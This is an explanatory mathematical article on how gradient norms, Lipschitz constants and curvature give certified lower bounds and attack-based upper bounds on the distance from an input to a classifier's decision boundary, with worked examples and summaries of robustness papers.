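# How gradient bounds and smoothness determine the distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary

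## Scores, decision regions and distance to the boundary

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It may sort emails into spam and not spam, or match an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. Most classifiers, including neural networks, compute one or more numbers from the input and use them to choose the label. A small change to the input shifts these numbers slightly, which can change the label if the input is near the boundary between two labels. The distance from an input to that boundary therefore measures how much the input can change without changing the label.

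We can bound the distance from an input to the decision boundary using how fast the classifier's scores change. If one label's score is clearly ahead and the scores can never change fast, the boundary cannot be very close, which certifies that the classifier is robust at that input. If the scores change fast at the input and keep changing at nearly the same rate around it, the boundary cannot be very far away, which proves that the classifier is vulnerable there.

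The question became pressing for neural networks in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make accurate networks mislabel it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each and classified digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. It mislabelled 1.64% of the test images, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, with pixel values running from 0 to 1) made it mislabel every image in the training set. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, made it mislabel only 5%. The harmful changes are rare among all changes of their size, so testing with random noise will mostly miss them.

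### Regions, boundaries and rivals

A classifier with two labels needs only one score function f, which maps each input x to a real number. The classifier assigns one label where f(x) is positive and the other where it is negative. The inputs that receive the same label form a decision region, and the surface f(x) = 0 that separates the two regions is the decision boundary. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines the boundary the same way. For example, if x is a real number and f(x) = 3x − 6, the boundary is at x = 2 and the positive region is x > 2.

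The boundary distance d(x) is the length of the smallest change to x that alters its label. For the score 3x − 6 and the input x = 5, it is 3. Length is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. The label of points exactly on the boundary is a matter of convention. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) counts them as part of the negative region, so a positive input changes its label when it reaches f = 0.

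A network with ten labels computes ten outputs and predicts the label with the largest output. To reduce this to the two-label case, we subtract the output of one other class from the output of the true class. The result is a score function that is positive wherever the true class has the larger output of the two. On a correctly classified input, all nine such scores are positive, and the label changes as soon as one turns negative, so d(x) is the smallest of the nine pairwise distances.

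This makes certifying harder than attacking. A certificate is a computed radius within which the label provably cannot change, so it must hold against every rival class. The formula of Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore takes a minimum over all rival classes. An attack guarantee is a proof that some change of at most a stated size alters the label, which requires only one rival class. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which must produce one named label, from untargeted attacks, which may produce any wrong one. A radius that rules out a targeted attack from "3" to "8" may still allow a change from "3" to "5".

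A certificate is therefore a lower bound on d(x) and an attack guarantee is an upper bound:

certificate ≤ d(x) ≤ attack guarantee

Bounds are necessary because the exact distance d(x) is usually impractical to compute. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing it for a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. If an attacker finds an adversarial example, d(x) can be no larger than the change that produced it, so the example is an attack guarantee for that input. A failed search gives no certificate, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

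Szegedy and colleagues allowed only changes to an image that keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. A certificate that covers all changes of a given size also covers the permitted ones. An attack guarantee derived without this restriction may not hold under it, because the guaranteed change may push pixel values outside that range.

### Robust, certified and correct

An input is robust at radius r if no change of size r or less alters its label. It is certified at radius r if someone has computed a certificate of at least r for it. It is correctly classified if the classifier assigns it the true label. Certification implies robustness, but there are no other implications among the three properties.

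*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the main cases in which robustness, certification and correctness do not occur together. A network trained on heavily altered data may be hard to fool with no way to prove it, so its inputs are robust but not certified. A simple formula certifies every input to a linear classifier, but the certificates are tiny if the inputs all lie close to the boundary. A classifier can also be confidently wrong at an input, and the certificate then guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Papers that report a robustness score therefore tend to give misclassified inputs a radius of zero, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does.

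Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate of at least a stated radius. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. At radius 0.5, certificates cover 60 of the 90, and an attack succeeds on another 15. Certified robust accuracy is then 60%, and accuracy under attack is 75%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two values because the remaining 15 images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Chiron and colleagues state that, in general, certified accuracy never exceeds true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack never falls below it.

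Dohmatob and colleagues instead measure vulnerability by the fooling rate, the share of inputs in a decision region that a change of size at most ε can move out of it. This definition ignores true labels, so an input counts as fooled even if the change corrects a wrong answer. They remark that this makes little difference for a very accurate classifier. Certificates give an upper bound on the fooling rate, because an input with a certificate of at least ε cannot be fooled, and attack guarantees give a lower bound.

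### Gradients and their limits

The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is the vector of partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length, the gradient size g, is how fast f rises in that direction. In one dimension, the gradient is the slope.

If f has Lipschitz constant K, its values at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points. For a smooth score on the whole input space, the smallest valid K is the supremum of the gradient size, which the gradient size may approach without reaching. Some papers bound the rate of change of the whole vector of class outputs instead of one pairwise score. The difference between two outputs can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector, which is why √2 appears in many published certificates.

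A score f has a Lipschitz gradient with constant L if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. K limits the slope of f, and L limits how quickly that slope can change. When f has second derivatives, they form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature of f in different directions. L bounds the Hessian's norm, which is the largest absolute value of these eigenvalues. In one dimension, L bounds the absolute value of the second derivative.

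| Score on the real line | Slope | Smallest K | Smallest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| sin x | cos x | 1 | 1 |
| sin(10x)/10 | cos 10x | 1 | 10 |
| x² − 1 | 2x | none | 2 |
| abs(x) − 1 | −1 or 1 | 1 | none |

The two sine curves have the same maximum slope, but the slope of sin(10x)/10 reverses ten times as often, which affects L but not K. The parabola has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope grows without bound, although K = 10 works between −5 and 5. This is one reason to bound gradients only in a neighbourhood of the input.

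The absolute-value score has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so no finite L bounds how fast its slope changes. Many neural networks have the same problem because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their scores are made of flat pieces joined at creases. Networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh do have Lipschitz gradients, as Dohmatob and colleagues note.

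Proofs of vulnerability also need a large enough gradient. The strong gradient condition with constant β requires g ≥ β, either throughout a decision region or for most inputs in it. The score 3x − 6 satisfies this condition everywhere with β = 3. The parabola satisfies it with β = 2 in the region to the right of 1, but fails it in the region between −1 and 1, where the slope passes through zero.

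### The linear classifier

For a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b with a fixed weight vector w, the boundary distance has an exact formula. The gradient is w at every input, so g = ‖w‖ and L = 0. A change δ turns the score into f(x) + w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ cannot be lower than −‖w‖ times the length of δ, so no change shorter than f(x)/‖w‖ can bring a positive score down to zero. A step of exactly that length straight against w does bring it to zero. The lower and the upper bound meet, and

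d(x) = f(x)/g

The score f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 at the input (3, 4). Its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance from the input to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), which lies 2.4 to the left of the input and 3.2 below it. A step of 4 straight to the left is not parallel to the gradient, so it would lower the score by only 12 and leave the label unchanged.

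With several classes, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes the same ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If class B trails the top class by 2 with a pairwise gradient of size 1, and class C trails by 6 with a pairwise gradient of size 12, the boundary with B is 2 away and the boundary with C is 0.5 away. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore 0.5.

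The linear case also explains why random noise is weak compared with a worst-case change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that random Euclidean noise must be on the order of √n times longer than the worst-case change to alter the label with some fixed small probability, where n is the number of input coordinates. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so √n is 28. In high dimensions, almost all of a random step runs parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√n of its length is perpendicular to it.

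### Other ways to measure a change

Norms other than Euclidean length can also measure changes to an input. The p-norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power p. In the limiting case p = ∞, it is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. If the p-norm measures changes to the input, the dual norm, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, measures gradients. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute change in a linear score is at most the p-norm of the input change times the q-norm of the gradient. Euclidean length is its own dual, while p = ∞ goes with q = 1 and p = 1 with q = ∞.

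In the example above, the weights are 3 and 4. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to the same amount (p = ∞), the distance is 20/(3 + 4), or about 2.86. If the total change across both coordinates is limited instead (p = 1), the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the larger weight, and the distance is 20/4 = 5. With a curved boundary, the choice of norm can also change which inputs are farther from the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) constructs points that all lie at Euclidean distance 1 from a parabola but at differing distances in the other norms.

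### Output margin against distance

The output margin is the value f(x), the lead of the chosen class over its rival. It differs from the distance to the boundary, but the two are easily confused, partly because the literature calls both "margin". *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) distinguishes them as class margin and input margin, respectively. Multiplying the example score by 100 raises the output margin at (3, 4) from 20 to 2,000 and the gradient size from 5 to 500. The distance is still 4 because 100f is zero exactly where f is, so the boundary does not move.

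Reported confidence, however, does change with the scale of the outputs. Softmax, the usual conversion of outputs into probabilities, turns a lead of 0.2 over a single rival into 55% and a lead of 20 into practically 100%, so the same input at the same distance from the boundary can receive either confidence. In temperature scaling, engineers divide a trained network's outputs by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. Chiron and colleagues show that this division reduces the output margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged. A large output margin is evidence of robustness only together with a bound on the gradient, as Brau and colleagues also point out.

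Rescaling the score does not change the ratio m(x) = f(x)/g, the normalised margin. For nonlinear scores, m(x) is only a first-order estimate of the distance and can be too small or too large. One example from Dohmatob and colleagues is a ball of radius r, with the score f(x) = (‖x‖² − r²)/2 positive outside it. If r = 1, a point 3 units from the centre has score 4 and gradient size 3, so m(x) is about 1.33, while the boundary is 2 away. If the sign of f is reversed, a point inside the ball, half a unit from the centre, has m(x) = 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away. At the centre, the gradient is zero and m(x) is infinite, although the boundary is at distance 1.

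## The inequalities that link gradients to distance

Throughout, x is an input with a positive score f(x), and d(x) is its distance to the boundary. We shorten these to f and d, and write g for the size of the gradient at x. If the score is linear, d is exactly f/g. Otherwise, the gradient changes on the way to the boundary, and d depends on how it changes. The table lists what several assumptions about that change imply about d.

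| Assumption about the gradient of the score | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Its norm is at most K | d ≥ f/K |
| Its norm is at least β throughout the positive region | d ≤ f/β |
| It is Lipschitz with constant L | d ≥ 2f/(g + √(g² + 2Lf)) |
| It is Lipschitz with constant L, and g² ≥ 2Lf | d ≤ 2f/(g + √(g² − 2Lf)) |
| Within radius R of x it differs from the gradient at x by at most θ, with θ < g | d ≤ f/(g − θ), if this value is at most R |

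None of these results is specific to neural networks, and most of them are older than the study of adversarial examples.

### When the gradient is nowhere too large

Move from x in a straight line to some other point x + δ. At each point of the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the gradient's component along the line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this component is never below −K, so the score falls by at most K times the length of the line:

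f(x + δ) ≥ f − K‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ < f/K, so no change shorter than f/K can alter the label. This proves d ≥ f/K.

The proof uses the gradient only at points on these lines, and only lines shorter than f/K matter, so the bound K needs to hold only in the ball of radius f/K around x. If K is known to hold only within radius R of x, the certificate is the smaller of f/K and R. The bound also doesn't need to hold at inputs in the ball that score above f(x). Any line from x to the boundary has a last point where the score equals f(x), and the score falls from f(x) to zero after that point.

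The proof also compares other points only with x. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to define an anchored Lipschitz constant, which is the largest rate of change between x and any other point. Their example is tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin. Its steepest slope is 1, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1. Its anchored constant at x = 2 is below 0.582, because the slope between that point and any other is an average that includes part of the curve's flat stretch. If tanh is the score, the boundary is at 0 and the score at x = 2 is about 0.964. The global constant then certifies a radius of about 0.964 and the anchored constant about 1.66, compared with a true distance of 2.

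A small K guarantees that the boundary is far away, but the boundary can also be far away when K is large. The score may be steep only in regions away from the input, or it may rise and fall steeply without reaching zero. For example, the score 2 + sin(100x) has slopes of up to 100 but never drops below 1, so no change to x alters the label. The certificate at x = 0 is still only 2/100 = 0.02, even though K = 100 is the smallest valid constant and equals the slope at that point. For neural networks, the values of K that people can compute are also often far above the smallest valid one, which makes the certificate smaller still.

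### When the gradient is nowhere too small

To prove that the boundary is near, we need a lower bound on the gradient. Suppose that the gradient norm is at least β at every input in the positive region. We start at x and move at unit speed, always in the direction of steepest descent, −∇f/‖∇f‖. If the gradient is continuous, such a path exists, because the gradient never vanishes in the region and so its direction is also continuous.

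Along this path the score falls at a rate equal to the gradient size, which is at least β. While the path stays in the positive region, the score after a length t is therefore at most f − βt. This bound reaches zero at t = f/β, so the path meets the boundary after a length of at most f/β. The straight line to that boundary point is no longer than the path, so d ≤ f/β.

The parabola x² − 1 satisfies the condition with β = 2 for x > 1. At x = 3 the score is 8, so the boundary is at most 8/2 = 4 away. Among inputs with scores between 0 and 8, the slope is at most 6 in absolute value, so the boundary is at least 8/6, or about 1.33, away. The true distance is 2. In general, if the gradient norm stays between β and K, the upper bound is K/β times the lower bound.

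The gradient norm must have a positive lower bound β, which is a stronger condition than never vanishing. The score eˣ has a positive slope everywhere, but the slope tends to zero as x → −∞, so no β > 0 bounds it from below. This score has no decision boundary, even though its normalised margin f/g equals 1 at every input.

Taken literally, the condition also excludes many ordinary classifiers. If the positive region is bounded and the score is differentiable, the score has a highest point inside the region, where its gradient is zero. But the condition only needs to hold for inputs that lie within f(x)/β of x and score no higher than x, because the path to the boundary only runs downhill and is never longer than f(x)/β. For example, f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2 is positive inside the unit ball and has gradient size ‖x‖. At an input with ‖x‖ = 0.8, the score is 0.18, and every input in the region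 that scores no higher has a gradient size of at least 0.8. The boundary is therefore at most 0.18/0.8 = 0.225 away, compared with a true distance of 0.2.

### The same result in optimisation theory

Researchers in optimisation have long studied inequalities of the form d ≤ f/β, which they call error bounds. Typically, f measures how much a candidate solution violates some constraints, and d is its distance to the nearest candidate that satisfies them. An error bound is useful because it gives an upper bound on this distance, which is hard to compute, using only β and the easily computed violation.

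Azé and Corvellec (2004) give a general version in *Characterizations of Error Bounds for Lower Semicontinuous Functions on Metric Spaces*. They replace the gradient size with the strong slope, which is the steepest rate at which the function falls in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, and is zero at a local minimum. The strong slope equals the gradient size where f is differentiable, and it also exists at kinks, so the result covers ReLU networks. For example, the score 1 − abs(x) has no derivative at its peak, but it falls at rate 1 on both sides, so its strong slope there is 1. The strong slope is also 1 in the rest of the positive region, so the bound d ≤ f/1 is exact at every input in that region.

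Their theorem assumes that at least one input has a score between zero and some higher level, and that the strong slope is at least β at every such input. It proves that the set of inputs with scores of at most zero is not empty, and hence that a boundary exists. It also proves that every input with a score f in the assumed range lies within f/β of this set.

At a kink there may be no unique downhill direction to follow, so Azé and Corvellec use Ekeland's variational principle instead of a path. The principle implies that if the score at x is less than βr above the lowest score within distance r, then some point closer than r to x has a score no higher than f(x) and a strong slope below β. Suppose the theorem fails at x, so that d is greater than f(x)/β. If we replace all negative scores with zero and take r = d, the score at x is less than βr above the lowest score, so the principle gives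 a point closer than d to x with a slope below β. This contradicts the assumption that the slope is at least β throughout the positive region, which contains every point closer than d to x.

The converse also holds. If, for every level γ in the range, each higher-scoring input lies within (f − γ)/β of the inputs that score γ or less, then the strong slope is at least β throughout the range. The strong gradient condition is therefore equivalent to these distance bounds at all levels. A bound at level zero alone is weaker. For example, the score x + sin x has slope zero at π, 3π and so on, so it fails the condition in the positive region for every β > 0. Yet its boundary is at 0, and f/d never falls below 0.78 for positive x, so d ≤ f/0.78 still holds there. A classifier that violates the strong gradient condition may therefore still be vulnerable everywhere.

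For convex scores the condition is easier to check. Azé and Corvellec show that the slope of a convex function above a level is never smaller than the smallest slope on that level. So if a boundary exists, a lower bound on the gradient there is enough. For example, the score (‖x‖² − 1)/2 has gradient size 1 on the unit sphere, so d ≤ f at every input outside the sphere. At ‖x‖ = 1.2 the bound is 0.22, and the true distance is 0.2.

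The theorem holds in any complete metric space, including the closed box of images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In this box, the strong slope measures only descent that stays inside it, so it can be much smaller than the gradient size. For example, the score x + 1 has slope 1 everywhere on the line, but on the interval from 0 to 1 its strong slope at 0 is zero, because 0 is a minimum there. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an attack from 0, and none exists, because the boundary at −1 is outside the permitted range.

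Azé and Corvellec trace the use of the variational principle for such questions to Ioffe's 1979 work in a more specific setting, and the study of the convex case to Hoffman's 1952 paper on systems of linear inequalities. Dohmatob and colleagues apply d ≤ f/β to classifiers. They call it a classical result and cite a later paper by Azé and Corvellec, *Nonlinear Error Bounds via a Change of Function* (2017), which extends the method to slopes that shrink as the function value falls. For example, the score x³ has slope 3x², which tends to zero at the boundary, so no β > 0 is a lower bound on the slope throughout the positive region. The cube root of the score has the same sign, and hence the same boundary, but its slope is 1. At x = 2 the transformed score is 2, so the bound is 2/1 = 2, which is the exact distance.

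### When the gradient changes slowly

The gradient of a neural network is easy to compute at a single input, but a lower bound on it over a whole region is hard to establish. To draw conclusions from the gradient at one input, we need a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, which is its Lipschitz constant L.

Move a distance s from x to x + δ in a straight line. After a distance t along the line, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most Lt. The linear approximation f + ∇f(x)·δ therefore accumulates error at a rate of at most Lt, and the integral of Lt from 0 to s is Ls²/2. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score:

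f + ∇f(x)·δ − Ls²/2 ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ f + ∇f(x)·δ + Ls²/2

Dohmatob and colleagues call this pair of inequalities folklore in optimisation theory.

The certificate comes from the lower bound. Whatever the direction of δ, the term ∇f(x)·δ is at least −gs, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f − gs − Ls²/2

The right-hand side falls as s grows and reaches zero at s = (√(g² + 2Lf) − g)/L. Multiplying numerator and denominator by √(g² + 2Lf) + g turns this into

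d ≥ 2f/(g + √(g² + 2Lf))

This form also works for L = 0, where it reduces to f/g.

The attack guarantee comes from the upper bound. Here we can choose the direction, and we step straight against the gradient, so that ∇f(x)·δ = −gs and

f(x + δ) ≤ f − gs + Ls²/2

The right-hand side is a parabola in s that starts at f, falls to its lowest value f − g²/(2L) at s = g/L, and then rises again. If g² ≥ 2Lf, the lowest value is zero or less, and the parabola first reaches zero at s = (g − √(g² − 2Lf))/L. The score must have reached zero by then, so

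d ≤ 2f/(g + √(g² − 2Lf)) ≤ 2f/g

The last step drops the square root, which is never negative. The boundary is then at most twice the normalised margin away.

If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length g/L against it lowers the score f by at least g²/(2L). This guaranteed decrease is enough to reach the boundary only if it is at least f, which is the condition g² ≥ 2Lf.

An input with score 1 and gradient size 5 has a normalised margin of 0.2. The table shows how the gap between the two bounds widens as L grows.

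| L | Certificate | Attack guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.276 |
| 12.5 | 0.166 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.153 | none |
| 200 | 0.078 | none |

At L = 2, the bounds determine the distance to within about 8%. The attack guarantee rises to twice the normalised margin at the threshold, L = 12.5. Above this threshold there is no attack guarantee, while the certificate continues to shrink gradually. At L = 20, for example, the guaranteed fall in the score is 25/40 = 0.625, which leaves a score of 0.375.

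The relative width of the interval depends on f, g and L only through h = 2Lf/g², which, like the normalised margin, does not change when the score is rescaled. The certificate is f/g times 2/(1 + √(1 + h)), and the attack guarantee, which requires h ≤ 1, is f/g times 2/(1 + √(1 − h)). At h = 1 these factors are about 0.83 and 2, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most 2.42 whenever the attack guarantee exists.

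Dohmatob and colleagues used the attack guarantee in 2022 as a step in a proof. Entesari and colleagues state both bounds as standalone results, for several classes and for other norms. With several classes, the attack guarantee is the smallest upper bound among the rival classes whose pairwise score passes the threshold, if there are any. When input distance is measured in a p-norm, g becomes the dual norm of the gradient, and L bounds how much the gradient changes, in the dual norm, per unit of input change in the p-norm. The step against the gradient becomes the step that lowers the linear approximation fastest. For p = ∞, this step changes every coordinate with a non-zero partial derivative by the same amount.

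Entesari and colleagues also work out when the certificate from L is at least as large as the certificate f/K. For two classes, their condition simplifies to

L ≤ 2K(K − g)/f

If K = g, the score is as steep at x as it ever gets, and knowing L adds nothing. If K is much larger than g, knowing L helps even when L is large. With f = 1, g = 5 and K = 10, the certificate from K is 0.1, and the certificate from L is larger for every L below 100.

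Like K, the constant L need not hold everywhere. The certificate requires it only in the ball being certified, and the attack guarantee requires it only along the segment from x to the predicted boundary crossing. In the example with L = 2, the gradient needs to change this slowly only within 0.21 of the input. If L holds only within a radius R and the certificate formula gives a larger value, R is still certified. If the attack formula gives more than R, it does not guarantee a crossing, because the step would leave the region where the bound on the score is valid.

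### Scores that attain the bounds

Quadratic scores show that neither formula can be improved if f, g and L are all we know. The score f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2 is positive outside the unit ball, has gradient size ‖x‖, and has L = 1. At ‖x‖ = 1.2, the score is 0.22 and g² − 2Lf is 1.44 − 0.44 = 1. The attack guarantee is 0.44/(1.2 + 1) = 0.2, which is the true distance, while the certificate is about 0.171. The attack guarantee equals the true distance at every input outside the ball, because g² − 2Lf is always 1 and the guarantee simplifies to ‖x‖ − 1.

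Reversing the sign gives f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2, which is positive inside the ball. At ‖x‖ = 0.8 the score is 0.18, and g² + 2Lf = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The certificate is now exact, at 0.36/(0.8 + 1) = 0.2, while the attack guarantee is about 0.271. At the centre the normalised margin is infinite, but the certificate formula still gives the true distance, √(2f/L) = 1.

The two scores curve in opposite directions. Outside the ball the score is convex, so it flattens on the way down and the boundary is farther away than f/g. A convex function never drops below its linear approximation, so d ≥ f/g for every convex differentiable score, even if L is unknown. Dohmatob and colleagues use this to show that their vulnerability results are close to the best possible. Inside the ball the score is concave and steepens on the way down. A concave function never rises above its linear approximation, so d ≤ f/g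 for every concave differentiable score whose gradient at x is not zero.

A single constant L allows for both upward and downward curvature, so only one of the two bounds is exact in each example. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, instead bound the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian separately. The certificate depends only on the lower limit, because downward curvature brings the boundary closer, and the attack guarantee depends only on the upper limit. For the score (‖x‖² − 1)/2, all eigenvalues equal 1, and setting both limits to 1 makes both quadratic bounds exact.

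Adding a constant shows why the threshold is necessary. For c > 0, the score f(x) = (‖x‖² + c)/2 is positive everywhere and has no boundary. L is still 1 and the gradient size is still ‖x‖, which can be arbitrarily large. A large gradient at x alone therefore does not imply that a boundary exists. The score never meets the threshold, because 2Lf = ‖x‖² + c always exceeds g² = ‖x‖², but the difference can be small. With c = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1,000, it is only one part in a million.

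Two scores on the real line match the earlier example, with f = 1, g = 5 and L = 20 at x = 0. The score 10x² − 5x + 1 has a minimum of 0.375, so it has no decision boundary. The score −10x² − 5x + 1 reaches zero at about x = 0.153, which is the certified radius. No proof that uses only f, g and L can therefore supply the missing attack guarantee.

### When the gradient can jump

A ReLU network has no finite L, because its gradient jumps at the creases, but the jumps may be small. Suppose that within radius R of x the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most θ, and that θ is less than g. On a straight step of length s ≤ R against the gradient at x, the score falls at a rate of at least g − θ. Hence

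f(x + δ) ≤ f − (g − θ)s

This reaches zero at s = f/(g − θ), so d ≤ f/(g − θ) if that value is at most R. Dohmatob and colleagues derive the inequality in this form and apply it to wide ReLU networks with random weights, whose gradients vary little over short distances. The same assumption also gives a certificate. The gradient norm is at most g + θ within radius R, so d is at least the smaller of f/(g + θ) and R.

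Suppose that a score of 1 falls with slope 5 for the first 0.1 units and with slope 4 after that. The score is 0.5 where the slope changes and reaches zero after another 0.125 units, so the boundary is 0.225 away in that direction. If the gradient varies by at most θ = 1 within a distance R = 0.3 of the input, the formulas give a distance to the boundary between 1/6 (about 0.167) and 1/4 (0.25). If this bound on the variation held only within R = 0.2, the certificate would still be 1/6, but the formulas would no longer guarantee an attack within 1/4, because 1/4 is greater than R.

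The attack guarantee also follows from the result on strong gradients, because a gradient that varies by at most θ has a norm of at least g − θ throughout the ball. The direct proof shows that, as with a Lipschitz gradient, one straight step reaches the boundary, and one gradient computation is enough to find the step's direction. The path in the earlier proof bends with the gradient, so an attacker who follows it has to keep recomputing the gradient.

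For a smooth score, θ can be set to LR, the largest gradient change that the constant L allows within radius R. The condition f/(g − LR) ≤ R then has a solution R only if g² ≥ 4Lf, which is twice the threshold from the quadratic bound. With f = 1, g = 5 and L = 2, the best choice of R gives an attack guarantee of 0.219, compared with 0.209 from the quadratic bound. The guarantee is weaker because setting θ = LR applies the largest gradient change in the ball to every point of the step. The quadratic bound instead uses L times each point's distance from x, which on average is half as much.

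## Global and local gradient bounds, 2013 to 2018

The certificate f/K requires a number K that is provably at least as large as the score's gradient norm at every relevant input. For a linear classifier, K is the norm of the weights. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, and nobody can check every input. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers derived certificates by multiplying bounds for the individual layers or by bounding the gradient only near the input. They also estimated the largest gradient norm from random samples, which does not give a certificate because the true maximum may be larger.

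### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues gave the simplest upper bound on K, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, in the paper that reported adversarial examples. The constants multiply because a network applies its layers in turn. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

The constants of most layers are easy to compute. A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, which does not affect distances. The layer's constant is the largest singular value of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the same product for other p-norms. For p = ∞, the constant of a layer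 is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W.

Szegedy and colleagues computed these constants for AlexNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The constants for its eight weight layers are between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 793,000, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation layers. If the top class leads by 10, the certificate is 10/(√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. In an image with 256 brightness levels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to one value is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certified ball contains no other image.

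Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large product does not prove vulnerability, and they suggested penalising the layer constants during training.

### Why the product is too large

Let the matrix A double the first coordinate of a vector and halve the second, and let B halve the first and double the second. Each has norm 2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of BA is 4. But B undoes A, so applying both leaves every vector unchanged, and the true constant is 1.

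Consider a deeper network that alternates A and B, with a ReLU after each. For any even number of layers, it leaves positive coordinates unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. If the score is the first output minus 1, then the input (3, 1) has a score of 2 and lies at distance 2 from the boundary.

| Layers | Product of norms | Certificate from the product | Certificate from the true K |
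|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000002 | 2 |

The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Any mismatch makes the bound too large, and the errors multiply with depth. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, but in this example only the bound grows that way.

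Inactive units are another source of error. The function abs(x) is the sum of two ReLU units, one applied to x and one to −x. The hidden weights (1, −1) and the output weights (1, 1) both have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. But only one unit is active at a time, so the slope of abs(x) never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

### The largest gradient in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the global constant with a local one. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival, with outputs f_c and f_j, and let K_j(R) be the largest norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j within distance R of the input x. They proved that the label cannot change within the radius

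max over R of min{ R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/K_j(R) }

The proof applies the argument for d ≥ f/K to each pairwise score inside the ball. It uses no information from outside the ball, so the certificate cannot exceed R. Increasing R raises this limit, but the larger ball contains more inputs, so K_j(R) cannot decrease and the ratio cannot increase. The best R is the one that equals the ratio, and a binary search finds it.

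The parabola x² − 1, which has no global Lipschitz constant, shows the trade-off in choosing R. At x = 3 the score is 8, and the steepest slope within distance R is 2(3 + R). The certified distance is the smaller of R and the ratio of the score to this slope. With R = 0.5 the ratio is 8/7, so the certified distance is 0.5. With R = 2 the ratio is 8/10, so the certified distance is 0.8. The largest certified distance is 1, reached at R = 1, while the boundary is 2 away.

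Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is a poor fit for good classifiers. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions determine the global constant, which then applies even to inputs far from them. Bounding the difference of two gradients also gives a tighter bound than bounding each gradient separately. If two outputs both rise with slope 5 in the same direction, the gap between them does not change, but adding the separate bounds allows it to change with a slope of up to 10.

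To use the theorem, we need an upper bound on K_j(R), since the exact maximum is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for networks with a single hidden layer and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The slope of each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the unit's input. Within distance R of x, the input to a unit with weight vector u changes by at most R‖u‖, which gives a lowest and a highest possible slope for that unit. The squared norm of the gradient difference is a sum over pairs of units. Using the highest slopes in terms with positive coefficients and the lowest in terms with negative coefficients gives an upper bound on this sum.

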